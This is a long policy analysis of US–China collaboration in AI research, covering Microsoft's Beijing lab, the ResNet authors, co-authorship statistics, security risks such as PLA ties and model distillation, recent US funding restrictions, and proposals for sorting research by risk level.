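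Americans probably hold much more in publicly traded shares. Both the current rule and the proposal exempt stock purchases, so neither stops an American pension fund from owning part of Alibaba or Tencent, which both develop AI models. Investors who buy those shares give the companies little advice or prestige. If Treasury adopts its proposal, publicly traded shares will be one of the few ways left for Americans to invest in Chinese AI.

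## Who gains when American and Chinese researchers work together?

Both countries appear to gain from joint AI research, though nobody has directly measured which gains more. China probably gained more in the early years, when American researchers had less to learn from their Chinese colleagues. The benefit to the United States seems to have grown as Chinese research improved.

The best-documented case is a 2015 paper on image recognition from Microsoft's lab in Beijing. Matt Sheehan's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019) traces who benefited from that paper.

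### What ResNet did

The paper is called "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", or ResNet for short. A neural network processes a picture in layers. Early layers typically pick out edges, and later ones pick out shapes and whole objects. More layers should let a network recognize more complicated things, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks worse because the training process couldn't find good settings for so many layers.

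"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the paper that introduced ResNet, solved this with a shortcut. A small group of layers receives an input *x*, computes a correction *F(x)*, and passes on *x + F(x)*. If no correction is useful, the group only has to learn an *F(x)* close to zero, and the input goes through nearly unchanged. Without the shortcut, the group would have to learn to reproduce its own input, which is surprisingly hard. The shortcut let researchers stack many more layers.

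The team won two of the most important image recognition contests of 2015. By July 2019 the paper had more than 25,000 citations, the most of any paper in any academic field over the previous five years. Sheehan cautions that this was partly because the method was easy to adopt, as it made a single addition to a technique that many people already used. Kaiming He, the lead author, writes on a personal website, *Kaiming He 何恺明*, that virtually all generative AI models now use the method, including the ones behind ChatGPT.

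### Where the authors went

All four authors had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived or worked anywhere else before the paper came out. Their American employer gave them jobs, colleagues and a research program, but they hadn't trained in America.

Microsoft's researchers put the paper online immediately after winning one of the contests, so competitors could use the method too. Sheehan thinks the company's head start was short, and that it gained more from the lab's improved reputation among computer science graduates. The authors all left:

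| Author | First move after Microsoft | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiming He | Facebook's AI laboratory in California | Tenured professor at MIT, part-time at Google DeepMind |
| Shaoqing Ren | Co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company | Vice president at the carmaker NIO, and a professor in China |
| Jian Sun | Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company | Died in 2022 |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Megvii | Chief scientist at StepFun, a Chinese AI start-up |

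Ren's profile at the University of Science and Technology of China, *Shaoqing Ren*, lists him as working at NIO since 2020 and at the university since 2025.

In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on a trade blacklist for its part in the surveillance of Xinjiang. Sheehan believed that Megvii's hiring of two of the authors had greatly benefited both the company and the Chinese surveillance agencies that bought its products.

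All four were in China to begin with, so China didn't gain talent when three of them stayed, and the lead author moved to America. The hawkish reading depends on what the other three learned at Microsoft that a Chinese employer couldn't have taught them. In 2015 that may have been a lot, since Chinese companies had only recently begun to build AI laboratories.

### What if Microsoft had closed the lab in 2012?

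Sheehan thinks China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab. But American officials weren't worried about Chinese AI when the lab opened in 1998, so he also asks what would have happened if they had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012.

By then He and Sun had been working together for three years. They might have transferred to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and written ResNet there, and Sun might then have kept working for American companies. Or they might have continued at a Chinese institution, such as the deep learning institute that Baidu founded in 2013. Baidu or a Chinese university would probably have published the method too. A government or military laboratory might have kept it secret, which would have been the worst result for everyone else. Sheehan doesn't say which was most likely.

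In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report from August 2026. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do top-level research and stay near their families. More people might have moved in 2012, when there were fewer good AI jobs in China. But if an American company were forced to close its lab in China today, most of the staff would probably go to work for Chinese employers.

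### A finishing school or a good investment?

The lab, now called Microsoft Research Asia, opened next to Tsinghua University. Its work contributed to Windows, Xbox graphics and a better way to type Chinese characters. In 2004 *MIT Technology Review* called it the world's hottest computer lab. The lab gave Microsoft early access to results in speech and image recognition, and a way to hire excellent engineers who didn't want to leave China.

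China gained a generation of technical leaders from Microsoft's AI lab in Beijing. By 2019, former staff included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and ByteDance's head of technology strategy. Chinese media compared the lab to the Whampoa Academy, which trained commanders for both sides of the Chinese civil war. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary’s AI Ambitions* calls it "something of a finishing school for China's tech elite" and points out that several of DeepSeek's top engineers had worked there. This complicates the picture of DeepSeek's staff as home-grown, because engineers could have learned American methods at the lab without leaving China.

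Both accounts are accurate but describe different beneficiaries. Microsoft's gains went to its shareholders and customers, many of them outside the United States. China's gains spread across its whole technology industry and grew as former staff trained others. An investment can therefore be sensible for a company but disadvantage its home country in some way. This is the critics' best argument, but it doesn't show that America lost overall, since American companies and universities also use the lab's published work.

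Some of the charges against Microsoft are weaker than they sound. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that Megvii reportedly trained its facial recognition software on a Microsoft database, but the database was public, so Megvii wouldn't have needed a partnership to use it. The article also mentions papers that the lab's researchers wrote with scientists from a PLA university, which is a more serious matter. AJ Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told The Dispatch that "one could write a war plan on Microsoft Word" but that responsible behavior becomes much harder to define with more advanced technology. Outsiders can't fully check what Microsoft has shared because there is no comprehensive public list.

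### Microsoft's partial retreat

For most of its existence, the lab attracted little attention in Washington. Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, which Sheehan co-wrote in 2023, observes that such links went largely unexamined for most of two decades. They drew more scrutiny as relations between the two countries worsened.

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was moving some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to a new lab in Vancouver (TechNode, *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada*, 2023). The move could have affected up to 40 people, according to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*. Microsoft disputed the report and said it would staff the new lab from around the world.

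In January 2024, The New York Times' *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* reported that Microsoft restricted the 200-person lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. The company also barred the lab from hiring or working with people from universities affiliated with China's military. Microsoft's researchers in China had also been kept off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Senator Josh Hawley responded by calling on Microsoft to shut the lab. "No American company should be partnering with China in any way on AI," he wrote, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*.

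Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been no discussion of closing the lab. But employees told The New York Times that the idea had come up, and two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Microsoft had considered it. Microsoft kept the lab open and expanded elsewhere. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* now lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore lab completed its first year in 2026, and Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) promotes the lab's ties with the local government, universities and industry.

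Microsoft earned only 1.5 percent of its global revenue in China in 2024, but two sources told Reuters that the company believed it needed a presence there to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Microsoft also profits from helping companies such as ByteDance operate abroad.

### How much joint research is there?

Most statistics count a paper as joint research only if it has at least one author at an institution in each country. They wouldn't count ResNet, because all four of its authors worked in Beijing.

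By that measure, the United States and China are each other's largest research partner in AI, with more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade. No other pair of countries produced as many, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). China is also the strongest AI research partner of Britain and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It also found that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

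Two countries that write a lot of papers will write many together even if they aren't especially close. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 made up about 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up 5 percent of Italy's. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) adjusts for size by comparing each pair's joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates. The United States and China worked together less than expected, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021 even as the number of joint papers rose.

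For the most selective research, the best recent count is WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, which covers papers at the NeurIPS conference:

| Conference year | All papers | Joint US–China papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

Joint papers were a slightly smaller share in 2025 than the year before. WIRED's reporter had an AI coding tool search the author lists for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many results as possible by hand, so the count may contain errors. It also misses collaboration inside American universities. For example, a paper by a student from Shanghai and a professor from Ohio, both at Stanford, counts as purely American. Such work is common, since studies of top AI papers cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that authors originally from China contributed at least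 as much to American AI output as authors from the United States did.

Across all the sciences, joint work has clearly declined. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a 2025 paper in favor of continued cooperation, cites National Science Foundation figures showing that joint papers fell nearly 20 percent, from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. A second database shows a similar decline from 2017 to 2024. Over those seven years, American papers with European Union co-authors rose by 21 percent, and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, because China kept its borders almost closed until early 2023, but politics probably explains a large part of it.

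The Quincy paper also says that joint work in AI has dropped sharply, mainly citing a 54 percent fall over a decade in a category called "advanced neural network applications". That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's nearly constant count. The category is narrow and AI researchers change topics quickly, so the fall may reflect a change in topics as much as a decline in collaboration. For example, joint papers on topic modeling, an older way of sorting texts by theme, also fell by about half, and many people who once worked on it have probably moved on to language models.

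### Do joint papers have more impact?

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) studied more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and counted a paper as joint if it had a co-author in the other country. It compared joint papers with others from the same year that had equally large teams and a last author at a similarly ranked institution, and measured impact by citations in the first two years.

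Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than comparable Chinese papers throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade and brought a significant advantage only in the last five years. The abstract says that both countries "have always been more impactful when collaborating", but "always" is true only of China. One would expect the change in the American results if Chinese partners had become more useful.

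The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the five leading AI conferences. Reviewers there aren't told who wrote the papers, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the authors' reputations.

The study also suggests that these partnerships come from researchers moving between the two countries. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China were nearly 20 times as likely to work with Americans as similar scientists in China who hadn't. For those who had moved from China to the United States, the difference was nearly 30-fold. The ties of people who moved to China weakened over the next decade, while those of people who moved to America grew slightly stronger. If moving does create these ties, visa rules that keep a researcher out today may also prevent joint papers ten years from now.

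### Better partners or better papers?

None of this proves that collaborating improves research. A scientist who can attract a partner in the other country is probably better than average already, and is more likely to go to the trouble for a promising idea. The resulting paper might have done just as well with a co-author in the same department.

AlShebli and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing papers with the same last author, and joint papers still did better. The comparison accounts for how good the head of the laboratory is, but not for which projects and students the head chooses for a foreign partnership. Joint papers could do better because professors save their best ideas for them.

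Joint papers may also get more citations simply because more people hear about them. A Chinese co-author's colleagues and former students in China are likely to read the paper and cite it. AlShebli and colleagues tested a related possibility by leaving out citations from the country that led each paper. For American-led papers, this still counts citations from China, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

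Better evidence would come from an event that ended collaborations for reasons unrelated to their quality, and the American crackdown came closest to that. Jia and colleagues found declines after the crackdown, as did Aghion and colleagues. These declines suggest that collaboration does some good and isn't just a sign of good scientists, but neither study is specific to AI.

### Who learns more now?

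When Microsoft opened its Beijing lab, Chinese computer scientists had much more to learn from Americans than the reverse, but that may no longer be true. In 2025 China passed the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China's contribution was also growing faster than any other region's. American companies still lead in the most advanced commercial models, which paper counts reflect poorly because their developers publish few details.

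Chinese science also depends less on foreigners than it used to. The Quincy Institute reports that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35 percent in 2000 to less than 18 percent in 2023. China's research kept improving while its ties with the United States shrank, so cutting the remaining ties would probably not stop that improvement, though some laboratories would suffer.

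Researchers in the two countries also benefit from each other's work without writing papers together. WIRED found that 292 papers at NeurIPS 2025 with authors at Chinese institutions used the transformer, the network design from Google that underlies today's language models, and 106 used Meta's Llama models. Sixty-three papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen is useful to American universities because it is an open-weight model, so researchers can examine its insides and modify it, which they can't do with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told WIRED that the two research communities are "inextricably enmeshed—and both benefit from the arrangement."

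That is probably right, but neither side needs joint projects for this kind of exchange, so the case for working together has to rest on tacit knowledge.

### What would America stop seeing?

If all joint work ended, American scientists could still read most Chinese papers. Chinese researchers are publishing more in domestic journals, mostly in Chinese, but AI translation has made the language less of an obstacle. Americans would lose the knowledge that isn't in the papers, such as which group in Beijing is about to overtake the others.

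The Quincy Institute argues that this loss would fall mainly on the United States, because China would go on learning from open American publications while Americans lost their early view of Chinese advances and risked "strategic surprise". Its evidence of how much Americans learn this way is mostly examples from other fields, such as earthquake monitoring and new materials, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI. A hawk could also answer that Chinese visitors to American labs get an early view too, including of what is failing. How much that matters depends on the lab. The most valuable American know-how about training large models is now inside a few companies, which don't share it with university partners, American or Chinese.

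People also pick up such things at conferences. In March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, which caused an uproar among AI scientists. If rules like this led many Chinese researchers to take their best work to conferences in China, Americans would miss the hallway conversations as well as the talks.

China could also find other partners more easily than the United States could replace China. AlShebli and colleagues found that American AI papers had the most impact when the foreign partner was Chinese, while Chinese papers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. They infer that the United States "may have more to lose" from discouraging joint work. They call this exploratory, however, and it has the same selection problem as their main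 result.

Gallo and colleagues found that India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have been moving closer to China in AI research and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have been moving closer to both. If direct ties between the United States and China ended, researchers in that second group would probably still share some of what they learned in Chinese laboratories with American colleagues, but the Americans would get it later and secondhand.

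## When is joint AI research a security risk, and where should the line be drawn?

Most joint AI research probably carries little security risk, because its main product is a paper that anyone can read. The risk is higher when a partner works for the Chinese military or a surveillance agency, or when the project gives the partner something the paper won't contain. American rules increasingly depend on who the partner is, so they can block harmless work with a listed university and allow risky work with an unlisted company.

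### How could a joint project do harm?

A joint project could pass on tacit knowledge, give a partner access to equipment or unpublished work, directly help a military project, or improve a surveillance system.

The best evidence that tacit knowledge matters comes from outside AI. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Software is easier to copy than a laser, since researchers can publish their code and anyone can run it, but the code doesn't show what they tried before it worked. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this know-how passes through university AI projects.

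Access to equipment is a simpler worry. A partner in Shanghai with an account on an American university's computing cluster could use chips that export controls keep out of China. There don't seem to be well-documented cases of this in AI. A co-author also sees results months before publication, which could be valuable in a field as fast-moving as AI. The clearest abuse of unpublished work was in medicine. In 2018 the director of the NIH warned that some reviewers had shared confidential grant applications with others, including foreign entities, though they didn't need a joint project to do so.

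The most serious possibility is that joint research directly helps a military project, which it can do without revealing any secrets. If a PLA engineer needs a better way to track moving vehicles, an American co-author may spend a year working on that problem. Researchers have found many joint papers with Chinese defense universities, but apparently no public case in which a joint AI paper led to a particular Chinese weapon. That is weak reassurance, because the PLA wouldn't normally announce where its software came from.

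Surveillance is easier to document, because the customers are often known. In 2018 MIT began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company. In October 2019 the US government blacklisted iFlytek over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and MIT ended the collaboration a few months later. An iFlytek company has since won more of the PLA's AI contracts than any other private supplier in CSET's data. The case shows how hard it is to know in advance what work a partner will later take on, though it doesn't show that MIT's research ended up in a police or military system.

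### Microsoft's papers with a PLA university

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's Beijing lab had co-written three papers in 2018 with researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university that later sent Guan Lei to UCLA. The subjects included face analysis and machine reading.

One of the methods used a person's face to work out what the surroundings looked like. Skin reflects light, so the software separates the bright highlights on a face from the skin's own color, calculates which directions the light came from, and produces a rough map of the lighting. Critics thought this could help the authorities learn about a place from a photo. The same calculation could help a film studio add a digital object to a scene with the right shadows.

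Samm Sacks of New America said the papers raised red flags because of the technology, the authors' affiliations and what was happening in Xinjiang. Microsoft replied that its research complied with American and local laws and that it published the work so everyone could benefit.

Microsoft's reply covers the papers but not its choice of partner. Anyone, including the PLA, could read about the lighting method, but only the university's researchers worked with scientists at one of the best AI laboratories in Asia and learned how they chose problems and fixed mistakes. By 2024 Microsoft had barred the lab from working with people from such universities, which suggests that the company had come to see the affiliation itself as a problem.

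### What have congressional investigators found?

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has tried to count how often federal money supports work with Chinese partners. Researchers usually acknowledge their grants in their papers, so investigators can look for papers that list funding from an American agency and have an author at a Chinese institution. They can then check whether that institution belongs to what the committee calls China's defense research and industrial base.

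| Report | Funder and period | Papers with Chinese partners | Share with defense-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pentagon, roughly a decade | About 8,800 | Nearly a quarter |
| September 2025 | Pentagon, June 2023 to June 2025 | More than 1,400 | More than half |
| December 2025 | Department of Energy, June 2023 to June 2025 | More than 4,300 | About half |

The committee may have used different lists of institutions each time, so the higher shares in 2025 aren't reliable evidence of a trend. The counts also cover all fields, though the 2024 report named AI, autonomy, hypersonics and directed-energy weapons among the subjects.

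In one example from September 2025, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, which does a lot of military research, to study how to make high-stakes decisions in uncertain environments. The US Navy's and Army's research offices provided part of the funding. The committee said the work could be applied to electronic warfare and cyber defense, which is plausible, but the same mathematics could also help an electricity company deal with a storm.

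An acknowledgment shows only that a grant supported at least one author, not that American money went to the Chinese partner or that the agency knew about the partnership. Large Chinese universities also do civilian and military research side by side, so the count makes little distinction between a chemist who studies batteries and an engineer who designs drones. The investigators counted published papers, so the results they counted were already public.

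The reports are good evidence that agencies didn't keep their money away from institutions that work for the PLA, but poor evidence of what the PLA learned. The Pentagon has the least excuse because it pays for research it expects to be useful in war.

### Does it matter if anyone can read the paper?

Critics of restrictions reply that ending joint work denies China little, because the results are open to everyone. The PLA can read a paper whether Americans wrote it alone or with Chinese partners. If the method is theoretical, or if the authors release working code, the Chinese partner gains little that other readers don't. ResNet, for example, spread around the world even though most of its users never met its authors.

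But sometimes the American authors wouldn't have written the paper alone. Without the partnership, the result might not exist, or might appear later and deal with a different problem. Ending the partnership would then keep the result from everyone, including the PLA. That could be worthwhile for a paper on tracking vehicles from the air, but it wouldn't be for one on detecting tumors.

The open-publication argument is also weaker when the hard part is making something work, because a visiting researcher picks up tacit knowledge that someone who only reads the paper doesn't. A visitor from a military laboratory can then apply that knowledge to projects that the American team never hears about.

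The risk of sharing tacit knowledge depends on what the partner could have learned at home. A student who wants experience training large models can now get it at Moonshot or DeepSeek, while most American universities can't afford to train them. This risk is therefore a better reason to protect a few specialized laboratories than to end ordinary academic collaboration.

### What can China get without a partner?

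A government could get American AI technology in several ways without joint research. One is theft, as in the case of Linwei Ding at Google.

The PLA can also get American AI models by downloading them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once people had the model. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the PLA has less need for American ones.

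Distillation takes more effort because the developer has to collect a huge number of answers from the stronger model. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn some of that too. But the developer can collect them with ordinary customer access and doesn't need a partner.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

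Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since American officials want support for a crackdown and Chinese companies want credit for their own engineering. If American companies manage to block distillation, the size of the gap afterwards should help show how much it mattered. But export controls on chips could slow Chinese developers at the same time, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

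Distillation copies the abilities of a leading commercial model, which almost no university project could offer. It is therefore a much bigger concern than joint papers for anyone who mainly wants to stop Chinese companies from catching up. But a university laboratory that specializes in sonar might teach the PLA how to find a submarine, which a chatbot's answers won't necessarily do. Closing one channel can be worthwhile even if others stay open, as long as it provided something the others don't.

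### What do the rules say?

American policy on fundamental research goes back to NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985. It says that such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and that the government should classify any work that national security requires it to control, so in principle a project is either secret or open.

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to re-examine the problem. Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020) reported JASON's conclusion that the country could remain both open and resilient. JASON wanted universities to treat undisclosed foreign ties as a breach of research integrity. It supported the 1985 policy and advised against creating new categories between open and classified research.

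The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 mostly followed this approach. Its ban on "malign" talent programs still allows ordinary joint projects, conferences and publications.

Since then, Congress has considered much broader bans. The SAFE Research Act could have cut off federal funding to scientists for working with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", including by co-writing a paper or advising a student. It would have counted collaborations from the previous five years, so a scientist could have become ineligible for something that was allowed at the time. The House added the bill to its defense legislation for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December 2025.

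In May 2026 members of Congress introduced a narrower bill, the SIRA Act, which would ban the use of federal funds for work with blacklisted Chinese entities. The ban would include joint papers, data sharing and co-supervising students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article citing *Science* in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Without waiting for Congress, the NSF said in a letter dated July 8 that it would prohibit the researchers it funds from working with organizations on the government's restricted lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The agency had previously decided such cases one by one. The ban also covers the organizations' employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

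The Pentagon widened its research blacklist that summer to include some of China's most prominent universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). It also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026). The audits ended more than 80 collaborations, according to an October press release from the Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026). That is about three per university, so the universities evidently didn't cut every tie to China. The total doesn't show how many of the projects were dangerous or how many were about AI.

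The White House budget office has proposed the broadest rule. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China. The new rule would in effect extend that ban to every federal agency, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The government received nearly half a million comments on the rule, which would also give political appointees more power over grants. About 88 percent of the 50,000 comments the Post analyzed were negative, though people who dislike a rule are more likely to write in. A funding law that President Trump signed on September 2 blocks the rule until December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

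A ban on joint research with a whole country would rule out work with earthquake researchers as well as drone engineers. Lists of specific organizations are more precise, but the sanctions lists miss most of the private and academic suppliers in CSET's data on PLA contracts. They could also rule out work with a linguist at a listed university.

Lists can also reduce what Americans know about the institutions on them. A rule like the one NeurIPS announced against papers from sanctioned institutions wouldn't stop anyone there from doing research, but it would make the results harder for Americans to find.

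### A traffic-light system

Researchers complain that they can learn from the rules what will get them into trouble, but not what is safe. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose sorting research fields into green, yellow and red categories. They wrote the paper for the Quincy Institute, which favors continued cooperation with China, but they accept that some work should be closed to foreigners altogether.

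One proposal rates each research field using three questions from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science: what kind of harm could a collaboration cause, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? A field is green if all three risks are low, and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Green work would be fully open, as under the 1985 directive. Yellow work would stay unclassified but would need registration or a case-by-case review. Red work would be classified or limited to Americans. Panels of scientists would rate the fields and update the ratings each year.

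The yellow category is the main innovation, and it is close to what JASON advised against. JASON worried that a middle category would gradually expand to cover research that should be open. Wagner and Simon answer, in effect, that an unofficial middle category already exists, because scientists avoid legal projects when they can't predict how officials will react. With a written standard, scientists would at least know what to expect.

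The proposal isn't ready to use for AI. Wagner and Simon place the whole field in red for now, as one of seven that need further division. They suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing could move to yellow or green, and that autonomous targeting should stay red. Computer vision, the subject of ResNet, is yellow in their discussion guide, but their main table groups it with targeting as "high-consequence". (They compiled that table with help from Anthropic's Claude.)

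They are also unclear about what yellow means for China. In one place they reserve yellow fields for "allied collaboration only", which would exclude Chinese partners, but elsewhere they say that Americans should seek out partners in fields where China leads. They partly resolve this in a table that limits some yellow fields, such as civilian robotics, to allies and marks others, such as applied data science, for partner-by-partner scrutiny.

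### Three sample projects

Wagner and Simon classify fields, but a university has to decide about individual projects. Suppose three American professors each want to work with a Chinese university on AI. The ratings in the table are based on Wagner and Simon's questions, though another reader could reasonably rate the second project differently.

| Project | Kind of harm | Likelihood | Consequences | Result |
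|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof about why large neural networks learn well | Low | Low | Low | Green |
| Software that follows vehicles across a city's traffic cameras | Elevated | Elevated | Moderate | Yellow |
| A drone swarm that finds and follows vehicles, with a PLA university | High | High | High | Red |

The proof should be an easy case because it would be published in full and needs no special equipment. But AI as a whole is provisionally red, so the professor would have to wait for a panel to divide the field. That would leave the kind of work Wagner and Simon want to protect worse off than it is now.

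The risk of the traffic project depends on details that the name of the field doesn't reveal. If the partner is a transport department and both sides use public video, the risk is modest. If the partner also supplies the police in Xinjiang, serious harm is likely, which makes the project red. The professor could lower the risk by using only public data, releasing the code to everyone and not giving the partner an account on the university's computers. These conditions would keep the partner from getting special access, but they wouldn't stop the police from using the published software.

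The drone project is red under any sensible rule. A ban on listed institutions would also catch it if the PLA university were on the list. The traffic-light system adds most in cases like the traffic cameras, where someone has to look at the partner, the data and the likely users before deciding. *Balancing Research Security and Openness*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also argues for careful case-by-case reviews, and says it is easier to quote Chinese government speeches than to find out what happens in laboratories.

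### Should rivals share safety research?

Research on AI safety is a hard case because Americans might want China to benefit from it. If a Chinese company loses control of a powerful model, the damage may not stay in China. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly gained from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how American weapons worked.

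AI safety research can't always be separated from research that makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. This can make a model safer, but it also makes the model more useful, including to an army that wants it to follow orders reliably.

Bucknall and colleagues look for four dangers in joint safety research. It could make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then compare four areas of work:

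| Area | Example | A main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's security |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI accidents | A country shapes the rules to favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster for something harmful |
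| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | The tests show a rival how to get more out of its own model |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but don't rule out the other two. How much a joint test reveals depends largely on its subject. Two countries could test models for biased answers together without revealing much. Testing hacking ability is more delicate, because the testers have to find ways to bring out the model's best performance, and those methods can then be used to improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" gave much better answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

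Verification is the most promising area because neither country can do it well alone. Amodei's proposed agreement with China would achieve little if each side had to take the other's word about its training runs. Each government would suspect that checking equipment designed only by the other was a spying device. A joint design would be easier to trust, although either side could try to build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

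These are judgments about risk, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to estimate the benefits in each area. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. But the paper's distinctions are more useful than a label like "AI safety", which a researcher could attach to almost anything. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that offensive and defensive cybersecurity are hard to tell apart, so a joint network-defense project could alarm both governments even if the researchers meant well.

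A ban based only on who the partner is would also stop verification projects. An exemption for listed topics, such as verification and accident reporting, would be easy to write, but officials would still have to check that the work matched its description.

### Who should have to prove what?

Both sides say they want to keep valuable research and stop dangerous transfers. CSIS's *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* calls for a strategy that keeps as much openness as possible while protecting intellectual property and national security. Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have asked for clearly defined boundaries between security and development. They disagree with Washington's hawks mainly about what to do when nobody knows whether a project is dangerous.

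Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, says the Pentagon's audits protect America's technological dominance. On this view, a university that wants to work with a Chinese institution should have to show that the work is safe, since a mistake could help the PLA and can't be undone. Wagner and Simon put more of the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They argue that the current approach exaggerates the downsides of cooperation and ignores those of isolation, including losing track of what Chinese scientists are doing.

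Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, published in November 2026, is an exchange between experts who disagree on whether to be more open or more closed. A single project can easily make America both stronger and more vulnerable, and there is rarely enough evidence to show which effect is larger, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. It makes sense to put that burden on the researcher for military partners and weapons-related work, and on the government for theory and most published civilian work. Wagner and Simon's register of yellow projects would help with the cases in between, because officials could check after a few years what the partners had done with the results.
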